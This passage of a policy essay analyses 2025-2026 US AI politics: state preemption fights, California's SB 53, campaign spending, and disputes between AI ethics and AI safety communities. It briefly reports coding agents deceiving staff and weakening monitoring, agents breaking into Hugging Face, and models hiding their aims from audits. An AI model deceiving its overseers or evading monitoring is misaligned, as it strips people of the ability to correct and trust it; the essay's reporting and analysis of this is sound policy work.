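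It might be reportable if the agent had deceived its developer. The law covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding work had "sought to deliberately deceive staff" and had taken steps to weaken its monitoring (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The law is hard to apply to this case because whether it shows a greater risk of catastrophe depends on forecasts the groups disagree about, so the legislators have left that judgment to an official.

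SB 53 does not help the family whose disability payments stopped, because a wrongful refusal is not a critical safety incident under the law, however many families it affects. The public will see only anonymised summaries of the incidents that companies report. Wiener widened support for his bill mainly by making it acceptable to the governor and parts of the industry, not by adding the ethics community's demands. SB 53 is therefore better evidence of agreement between safety advocates and companies than between the AI safety and AI ethics communities.

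### Offers to split the coalition

In June 2026, the White House offered to accept three measures in return for preemption, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). These were the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal age verification law, and the NO FAKES Act, which protects people against unauthorised digital copies of themselves. Blackburn had sponsored both acts, and the offer came close to meeting the terms she set during the 2025 fight, when she said Congress should pass protections like these before it blocked the states.

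The deal seriously tempted parents' groups, which had campaigned for the Kids Online Safety Act for years. Garcia nevertheless told Curi that "we don't trade lives". Free speech groups also objected. Privacy campaigners who dislike age checks would have got a federal rule they opposed and lost state laws they wanted. Unions and AI safety groups would have received almost nothing.

A few days earlier, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a 269-page draft bill, the Great American AI Act, meant to appeal to a different part of the coalition. It would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, a stricter duty than anything in SB 53. In exchange, it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*,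 2026).

AI safety groups had the most to gain from the audits, but one of them said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer advocates opposed the plan, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. The ban on state laws about AI development would have fallen most directly on laws like SB 53. Rules on how employers use AI would have been in less danger, at least on paper, so the unions may have opposed the plan out of solidarity, or because they expected courts to read the ban broadly.

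In October Anthropic, which safety advocates had often counted as an ally, made a third offer. It circulated a draft federal bill that would override some state laws, including SB 53, which the company had endorsed a year before. Under the bill, as Lau and colleagues describe it, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could ask a court to block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to threaten to kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or to cost $1 billion, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

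The draft would have restored some of what SB 1047 lost by allowing a release to be blocked on these grounds, which neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act does. Safety advocates still called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already in the House. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Anthropic said it would revise the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds.

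None of these offers has become law. Garcia's refusal is some evidence of loyalty among the groups, but waiting was also a good strategy. By the autumn, opponents of preemption could expect a friendlier Congress in January, and child safety advocates had other ways to get what they wanted. The House had passed a bipartisan online child safety package by mid-July (Miller, 2026, *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety*). In the Senate, Josh Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin got a bill that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms into a proposed amendment to the defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). A group that can hope to win its own bill has less reason to trade away its allies' laws, so the offers will be harder to refuse if those bills fail.

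### New rules in 2026

California passed far more AI law in September 2026 than Congress did all year. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe several groups of bills that Newsom signed:

- SB 813 and AB 1405 set up state systems for certifying independent evaluators of AI and registering auditors.
- Thirteen bills protect children online. One of them, SB 1119, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have crisis protocols and parental controls, and to undergo outside child safety audits.
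- Seven bills regulate the energy and water that data centres use.
- SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, forbids employers to leave decisions on discipline and firing to AI alone.

Nearly every group in the coalition got something, but usually in a separate bill. Parents could get audits of chatbots without accepting safety researchers' theory of loss of control, and unions could support SB 947 without saying anything about superintelligence. This agreement is looser than the joint declarations suggest, because the groups can work in parallel and tolerate one another's bills without negotiating a common text.

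It also leaves the weaker groups exposed. Newsom vetoed several other bills that unions supported, including one that would have restricted replacing mental health workers with AI. The child safety groups obtained mandatory outside audits in a year, while the AI safety groups had lost theirs in two successive bills. Politicians find it hard to vote against protecting children, which probably explains much of the difference.

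Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. The White House preferred an accord, which Trump signed with the heads of six companies on 29 September. The companies committed to internal controls, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Those promises resemble what the two sides of the timelines dispute had asked for in 2025, but they are voluntary. A separate bill against sexual deepfakes passed the Senate in January, but the House had not taken it up by mid-November.

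### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of them. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that some Ohio towns banned data centres outright, and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. A community in Wisconsin will require voters to approve any development costing over $450 million. Several other measures were only advisory. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

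Gage sees this as the fight that unites populists of the left and right against the Tech Right. But the votes are weak evidence about AI policy in general. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters were worried about electricity bills and local control. A resident who objects to the noise of cooling fans can vote for the same ban as someone who wants to slow the training of dangerous models. Building the data centre in the next county might satisfy the resident, but it wouldn't slow the training.

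### What the campaign money bought

AI-focused political committees spent about $72 million on the federal elections, by the count Gage uses. Leading the Future, a network funded by the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, wants light rules and preemption. Public First, which received $40 million from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Two smaller populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, spent against candidates they considered too close to the industry. Pro-safety committees, including the populists, spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million on the industry's side. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's total of $79 million.

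The pro-safety side had more money, much of it from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic has an interest in which rules Congress adopts, as its October draft showed.

The most expensive test came in June, when Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and pro-safety committees spent $19 million for him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and told the companies on both sides that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future could claim to have punished Bores for a law it disliked, but the candidate who beat him did not oppose regulation either.

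Both networks had impressive records before November, but such records can mislead. According to a summer article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's committees raise their win rates by giving money to candidates who are almost certain to win. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. It lost all three competitive general election races that Gage lists, including the South Carolina Senate race, where it had spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham.

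The populists' eleven targets were ten people, because both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. All ten lost, which appears to be the best record of any coalition, but nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats won large majorities in both chambers. Only the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, cannot be explained by the swing between the parties.

Public First's results show the same problem more clearly. It supported candidates of both parties for the same reason, and on Gage's list all four of its Democrats won and four of its five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. If candidates' positions on AI had decided these races, the Republicans with pro-safety money should have done better.

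One result may matter for legislation whatever caused it. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress.

### Coalition, public opinion or events?

Public opinion is the strongest rival explanation for the results of 2026, because politicians do not need a coalition to persuade them to take a popular position. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress (Hendrix, 2026, *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*). The question combined the two subjects, so the poll does not show how many of these voters were thinking of rogue AI and how many of their electricity bills. Candidates had noticed the mood, and Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis cited in *A generative election*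 (Merchant, 2026).

The Senate vote, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all came before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in cannot explain them. California's two bills on evaluators and auditors had also been before the legislature since early 2025, although the summer's news may have made them easier to sign. The clearest response to the break-in and the incidents that followed it came from companies and the White House. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to slow down, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, and the accord followed. In Congress, Republican objections blocked two safety bills despite the summer's incidents.

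A coalition's influence is clearest in July 2025, when the industry had the support of the White House and the House of Representatives, and AI was not yet a leading issue for voters. A compromise was ready, but it collapsed when allies of the senator who had negotiated it told her it was worthless. Even in that case, attorneys general and governors had their own powers to defend and would probably have fought without help from AI campaigners. For the state laws, a governor's approval and a split within the industry seem to have mattered at least as much as broad support, since SB 1047 had broad support and failed.

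### Why blocking has been easier

Agreement has gone further on blocking laws than on passing them, particularly in Congress, partly because blocking takes fewer votes. The new Senate will have 56 Democrats and the House at least 259, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. From January, a majority in either chamber can stop a preemption bill. To pass an ordinary bill, Democrats will need four Republican senators to end debate and the signature of a president who says he will not hinder the industry. Overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members, two thirds of each chamber.

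Blocking legislation is easier than passing it, so the coalition's record of vetoes does not prove that its members agree on very much. The industry's allies used the same advantage to stop the safety bills in September.

The other reason is that blocking a clause requires less agreement than writing a law. The groups that defeated preemption all preferred existing state powers to one clause. They never had to choose between an audit, a tax and a ban, because each could hope that some state would adopt its favourite. A federal law would need one definition of an incident, one regulator and one budget, and the groups disagree about all three. The child safety laws suggest that groups agree on new rules more easily when everyone can recognise the harm and the remedy is specific.

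Vetoes have constructive effects. If the ten-year ban had passed, California might have been unable to enforce SB 53 and New York might never have finished the RAISE Act. But supporters of preemption can try again after each veto, and they need to succeed only once.

The new Congress will probably not make this simpler. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, while some incoming committee leaders oppose one to protect their own authority. Democrats will also hold 30 governorships and full control of six more states, so the states may well act first. As they pass more laws, companies will have more reason to offer real federal duties in exchange for a single national rule. So far, the groups have been able to refuse such offers because they were poor. A bill with compulsory audits, strong child safety rules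 and an override of state employment law would be much harder for them to refuse together.

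## Why do some groups refuse common ground?

The coalitions that defeated preemption were broad, but some prominent critics of AI have argued for years against working with people who fear it for different reasons. Some AI ethics researchers think joint statements strengthen the companies they want to restrain. Some people who expect extinction think modest shared rules would make the public feel safe when it isn't. Defenders of open technology fear that measures to prevent catastrophe would give too much power to too few people.

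### The letter of March 2023

The quarrel became very public with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has collected 31,810 signatures. The signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. They also wanted new regulators, audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the signers were not asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products.

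The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors on that paper objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They said talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to document their training data and model designs, and content moderators, gig workers, artists and immigrants to have a say.

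The two groups' demands overlapped a good deal, since both wanted people to be able to recognise synthetic media and developers to be accountable for their products. Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because the signers had raised concerns about propaganda and job losses. But the signers had made no demands about training data or the treatment of the people who label it.

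Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign for the opposite reason: he thought a six-month pause was too short. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, half the time since researchers first proposed artificial intelligence.

### Credibility for the companies

A company that warns its product might end humanity is also telling investors how powerful the product is. An ethics researcher who signs a statement about that danger lends her authority to the sales pitch, whatever she intended. Gebru and colleagues add that if people think of a chatbot as a mind, they will blame the chatbot for the harm it does instead of the company that built it.

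In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) apply similar reasoning to the break-in at Hugging Face. They argue that the models did not go rogue, because a language model only extends the story its instructions began and cannot step back to question it. They think talk of rogue AI conceals the real risk. Archer works on responsible AI at Microsoft, so he is not a neutral judge of how much control companies have.

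In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) call the middle ground "untenable" because it requires "carrying water for these clearly bad actors". They are criticising people who admit the harms of AI but defend its responsible use. They do not discuss coalitions with the AI safety community, but their argument extends easily to such coalitions because many joint texts praise AI's benefits in one paragraph and warn of its dangers in the next.

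The main reply is that this objection applies much more to shared descriptions of AI than to shared rules. A law that requires companion chatbots to have crisis protocols does not commit its supporters to any view of digital minds. Bender and Muldowney themselves advise against treating everything sold as "AI" as one technology. For example, they say that journalists find software that reads printed text useful, but that its usefulness does not justify chatbots. Legislators who followed this advice would write narrower bills, which people who disagree about AI in general would find easier to support.

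The charge of hype has also become weaker. Bender and Muldowney say that people who cite scientific results achieved with AI usually rely on hype-filled media coverage, but that objection no longer holds for mathematics, where computers have checked proofs that AI helped to find. The worry about who benefits remains, because a company can also profit from true claims about its product's power. The worry about blame is easier to answer, because a legislature could treat an AI system's unpredictability as a reason for stricter liability, just as many legal systems hold a tiger's keeper liable for the harm it does even if the keeper was careful.

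### The ideologies behind AGI

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a historical case against cooperation in a 2024 paper. They trace the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that people in the movement to build AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. If they are right, cooperation would ally the ethics community with the movement that produced the problem.

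Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts part of this. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will decide much of humanity's future and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists fear AI without wanting posthuman minds. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because someone who believes AI might cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it under almost any philosophy.

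An idea's origins cannot show whether it is true, but they may be a reason to be careful about who drafts a joint text. Even Torres signed the 2026 joint statement against Anthropic, which did not require signatories to accept the goal of AGI.

Gebru and Torres also make a technical argument that is harder to answer. According to their abstract, as reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, similarly says in *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* that there is no set of tests that would show that an AI system was not going to "go rogue". Two camps that distrust each other therefore both doubt the safety tests on which many compromise proposals depend. A regulator can still test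 for a particular ability, such as breaking into a network, but a model that fails to do this in a test may be dangerous in some other way.

### Who sets the agenda?

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, says it takes long-term risks seriously but doubts that it could work with longtermists as equals. Müller and Spielkamp explain its reasons in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Longtermists think effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Suppose one of them believes that ten million billion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then be worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. No biased arrest or cancelled benefit would matter as much to her, so she would always have a reason to devote the next dollar or hearing to preventing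 extinction. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while such frameworks dominate.

They also argue that these ideas have money and political access behind them. Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and a fellowship it funded placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Critics of the pause letter made a similar complaint. The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, the largest donation the institute listed, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

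Brennan replies that large funders such as Open Philanthropy split their money between causes that help people now and causes that help people later. Most people who fear AI can also make their case without counting future generations. If there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a few decades, the expected toll is 800 million people who are alive today. An ethics researcher who thinks the chance is negligible would calculate a toll close to zero, so the two sides mainly disagree about the probability. Müller and Spielkamp object that such a figure is a personal judgement, not an observed frequency. This is true, but a figure close to zero is also a personal judgement.

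The concern about agendas is harder to dismiss. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, for example, has no union or church on its steering committee. A smaller partner could ask for a veto over joint texts, but it may not feel free to use that veto if it depends on a richer partner for its budget.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The distraction argument is partly a claim about what ordinary people pay attention to. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Some participants read five news headlines about existential risks, each with a short introduction. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and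 a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only their content would differ.

The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument were right, they should also have lowered concern about immediate harms. They had these effects:

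| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After a correction for the number of tests, only the +0.18 was statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction to what the distraction argument predicts. The −0.42 is in the predicted direction and narrowly missed significance. But the third study was larger, and its participants rated every outcome, while each participant in the second rated only one of each kind. The third study's reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect on impact, which makes a true effect of −0.42 unlikely. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential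 ones.

These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make the public care less about bias or misinformation, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A survey participant can rate every danger highly, while a legislative committee with time for ten hearings has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes in a review of the debate that the experiments leave open how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) urges people who do accountability work to avoid "decoys".

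The evidence that extreme risks distract legislators from present harms is mixed. California's SB 53 covers some forms of lost control but not a wrongly cancelled disability payment, which fits the distraction argument. But a year later the same legislature restricted automated firing and passed thirteen bills to protect children online. In Britain, a House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The ethics community's warning had evidently reached at least some legislators.

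Attention is finite, but the share that goes to AI can grow. If total funding for work on AI's harms rose from 100 to 200 while the ethics share fell from 50% to 30%, ethics researchers would receive 60 instead of 50. They would be better off but still have good reason to feel outspent. Testing the argument would require comparing grants, hearings and regulators' staff before and after the warnings of 2023, and estimating what would have happened without them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study, although they suspect that it and other economic and political interests may be the main drivers of confrontation between the two fields.

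### "Off switch" or nothing

Yudkowsky and Soares reject modest measures because of what they expect to happen. *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, calls human extinction the default outcome unless governments halt AI development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and finds that all but one carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In the exception, governments build an "off switch" (the ability to monitor and restrict AI development) and then probably use it for a long halt.

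People usually make a technology safe by learning from accidents, but Yudkowsky argues that nobody would survive the first serious mistake with a superhuman AI. On the If Anyone Builds It website, he and Soares also reject waiting to see how things develop, because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. This counts against a halt that starts only when an agreed warning sign appears, because the two camps could choose the sign in good faith and still see it too late.

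Half-measures that groups agree on might even make things worse. If a model passes an audit, its maker can tell the public that independent experts have checked it. But if the tests can't detect a model that hides its aims, people will worry less without being any safer. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* makes this argument against safety research as a whole, pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic both began as efforts to make AI safer.

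Krueger adds that partial rules are harder to enforce than a halt. Suppose the United States and China agree to allow only some kinds of training. Inspectors would have to find the chips, the two governments would have to agree on which computations to permit, and each government would have a reason to prefer tests that favoured its own models. A country that left the agreement could adapt an existing model within days. If the agreement had removed advanced chips and the factories that make them, it would probably need years to rebuild them, which would give the others time to negotiate.

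Krueger sets aside the political difficulty of getting a halt adopted. One reader replied that someone could accept everything he says about enforcement and still prefer regulation for its other advantages. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is sympathetic to slowing AI down, but says the hard questions are whether particular restraints would be feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries.

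Whether audits do harm depends largely on how they affect the chance of a halt. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% if governments do nothing, 18% with audits and 1% with a halt, and that a halt has a 30% chance of happening without audits. The overall risk without audits is then 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 20%, or 14.3%. If audits reassured legislators enough to lower the chance of a halt to 20%, the overall risk would rise slightly, to 14.6%. But if a halt had only a 10% chance without audits, audits would reduce the overall risk from 18.1% to 18% even if they ruled out a halt. The case against modest measures is therefore weakest for people who think a halt is very unlikely.

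Audits and reports might also make a halt more likely by giving legislators evidence of danger. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after the Hugging Face break-in and the incidents that followed. *Treaties, regulations, and research can be complements*, a reply to Krueger, argues that national rules on audits and liability can supply some of the enforcement a treaty would need. It adds that a treaty would be the wrong place to deal with fraud and discrimination, which mostly need national laws.

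### Who would hold the switch?

An authority can't enforce a limit on training unless it knows who owns advanced chips and what they run on them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and want to limit how many such chips an individual can own and ban some research. Critics fear that these powers would outlast the emergency, since nobody could prove that the danger had passed. If governments licensed a few companies to continue, only those companies would have the strongest models, and everyone else would depend on their prices and rules.

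Open-weight models reduce that dependence, because a hospital or a university can keep running a copy whatever the developer decides. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote one paper that calls such models "likely essential" protection against a change in corporate strategy, and another that warns access can be colonial if it costs too much. They sorted the arguments in papers that engage with both fields into fifteen themes. Only one theme, openness and security, was significantly more common in some modes of engagement than in others.

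Yudkowsky and Soares reply on their website that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies. A complete halt would leave no licensed company with a monopoly on new models, so fear of corporate monopoly is a better argument against licensing than against a halt. But a halt would still involve surveillance of chips, which would give power to whoever carried it out.

Both sides fear a mistake they could not undo. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and security agencies rarely give up powers they have acquired. This fear is a much weaker objection to disclosure requirements, particularly those that fall on a few large companies. SB 53's strictest requirements, for example, do not apply to university laboratories or small open-source projects.

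### Do present and future harms have the same causes?

Several researchers think the dispute over priorities rests on a false choice. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is a single event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that ends or ruins humanity's future. Accumulative risk builds as manipulation, surveillance, insecure software and economic disruption slowly weaken institutions, until a shock that society could once have absorbed becomes a catastrophe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest placing algorithmic bias and loss of control on one continuum of unequal power and lost human agency.

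*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that harms from existing AI may magnify other existential risks. The pause letter cited this paper in the same footnote as *Stochastic Parrots*, so its drafters knew of an argument that might have appealed to both sides. Despite their doubts about dialogue, Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar process, in which human rights violations erode democracy, the weakened democracy cannot coordinate, and society therefore fails to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI.

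Other writers look for common ground in how people make decisions about risk. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher recommend evaluating particular risks separately from the politics of risk, and warn that a continued quarrel could leave both kinds of risk unmanaged. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argue that technical experts alone should not decide which harms count. Some safety advocates go further and say that both communities have the same opponent, a handful of companies that can impose risks on everyone else without asking.

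This last argument is the most useful for building a coalition, but groups that agree on the cause of a problem do not always agree on the remedy. Suppose an ethics researcher and a safety researcher both think that three companies have too much power. The ethics researcher might support a bill to break each company into three. The safety researcher might oppose it, fearing that nine competitors would race harder than three and be more difficult to inspect.

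Arguments from common causes can also be disrespectful to the people they are meant to include. A family that has lost its disability payments has a complaint whether or not automated decisions will contribute to the collapse of civilisation. If safety advocates support the family only because its case could be an early step towards catastrophe, they may lose interest when someone identifies a more direct path. The claim that harms accumulate is also hard to test. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their paper a first step and suggest that later work could estimate how likely the different paths are.

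### When open confrontation is useful

Groups often reach agreement by leaving things unsaid, so seeking agreement is a poor way to raise a subject that one side would rather avoid. Gebru and colleagues drew attention to traumatised content moderators and immigrants at automated borders in a debate about digital minds. If they had quietly signed the letter in return for a stronger clause on watermarks, those people would probably have gone unmentioned. Seven months later the Future of Life Institute published a joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice on both present harms and emerging threats, and in 2026 it invited unions to help draft its declaration. The criticism may have contributed to these moves, although the institute also had other reasons to want allies.

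Critics are also more likely than allies to question a vague demand. Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", which a government would have had to define to enforce the pause. Supporters collecting signatures had little reason to raise the question.

An unpopular demand can also do some good. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* argues that calling for measures most people do not yet support helps make politicians willing to discuss them. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that people who hide their fear of extinction behind worries about jobs or water use are being dishonest, and that audiences notice. Their demand for a halt looked extreme in 2023, yet the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence has collected more than 134,000 signatures. New AI systems probably changed opinion more than any campaign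 did, but a coalition that had agreed to mention only audits could not have offered the public a prohibition to sign.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that confrontation can reveal whose evidence people treat as authoritative and which problems funders take seriously, and that bridging may sometimes weaken governance. They also describe confrontation going wrong when critics accuse the founders of AI safety of malicious intent or dismiss ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers", attacks that give the other side nothing to answer or correct.

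A group can refuse to sign a joint statement with its opponents and still support a bill they both want. Gebru and colleagues could campaign alongside safety advocates for a law on training data while still saying that those advocates are wrong about digital minds. If they opposed the bill because of who else supported it, the artists and content moderators they wanted to protect would also lose the law's benefits.

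## Which joint bodies let members keep disagreeing?

A group can sign a joint statement and then go back to arguing with the other signers. Joining a standing body is a bigger commitment, because the body will keep publishing in its members' names, sometimes on questions that divide them. Members have to accept each text, object to it or leave. How hard that choice is depends a good deal on who picks the members, who settles the wording when they disagree, and whether those who lose an argument can publish their dissent.

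### Forms that trappers could fill in

In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer published a study of how a zoology museum in Berkeley had built its collection in the early twentieth century. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how environments shape evolution. Amateur collectors wanted a record of California's disappearing wildlife, and trappers wanted money. Grinnell got them to use a standard method to record where and when they caught each animal, without trying to convert them to his theory. This gave him usable data whatever they thought it was for.

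Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects. Each group can use a boundary object for its own purposes, but it keeps enough structure for everyone to recognise it as the same thing. They concluded that people can cooperate without first reaching a consensus. The form in the imagined incident reporting law would be a boundary object, because a company would fill in the same boxes whether the reader was looking for discrimination or loss of control. The word "accountability" is flexible enough but makes a poor boundary object, because two groups can both use it without having to do anything in common.

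In a 2001 article, the political scientist David Guston described boundary organisations, the institutions that produce boundary objects. He said they include people from both science and politics, along with professionals who mediate between them, and answer to both sides. The US Congress once had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, whose governing board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The office usually set out policy options without recommending one, so that both parties could use its work. Despite this neutrality, a new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995.

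### Who has the last word in the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park requested the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The UK government (2025) has agreed to provide the report's secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term host.

More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, but they do not control the report's text. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. The chair appointed the writers and tried to reach consensus with the panel. If that failed, he decided, and panel members who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and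 colleagues (2026) describe the panel's role as "technical feedback only" and give the writers full discretion.

A government therefore cannot delete a passage it dislikes, but nobody can claim that the government endorsed it either. The same applies to individuals, which helps explain the range of contributors. The writing group included Sayash Kapoor and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and the senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, Geoffrey Hinton and Alondra Nelson. Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, had co-written the 2020 critique of the labels "near-term" and "long-term".

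The treatment of loss of control shows how such a group can write about something it disagrees on. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly": some consider it implausible, and others think it could lead to human extinction. They then divide the question into three conditions. AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and people would have to deploy them in settings that gave the systems the opportunity.

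A sceptic can accept this breakdown without raising her estimate of the danger, because she can point to the part she doubts. She may think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch a misbehaving system in time. Someone who expects catastrophe can use the same breakdown to argue for more research on each part. This makes the passage a good boundary object, and more useful to a legislator than a statement everyone could sign saying that AI poses "serious challenges".

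Its weakness is that the key points on loss of control refer to "some experts" without giving numbers, so readers can't tell whether the field is divided 50 to 50 or 95 to 5. The evidence also dates quickly. Bengio and colleagues used work published before December 2025, so their account was more than seven months behind when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That is still a much shorter lag than the four years between assessments under the Montreal Protocol.

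### Why the report recommends nothing

The British rules of 2024 required the report to be neutral on policy, and the second edition remains so. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. They do not say which mistake is worse, since that depends partly on values.

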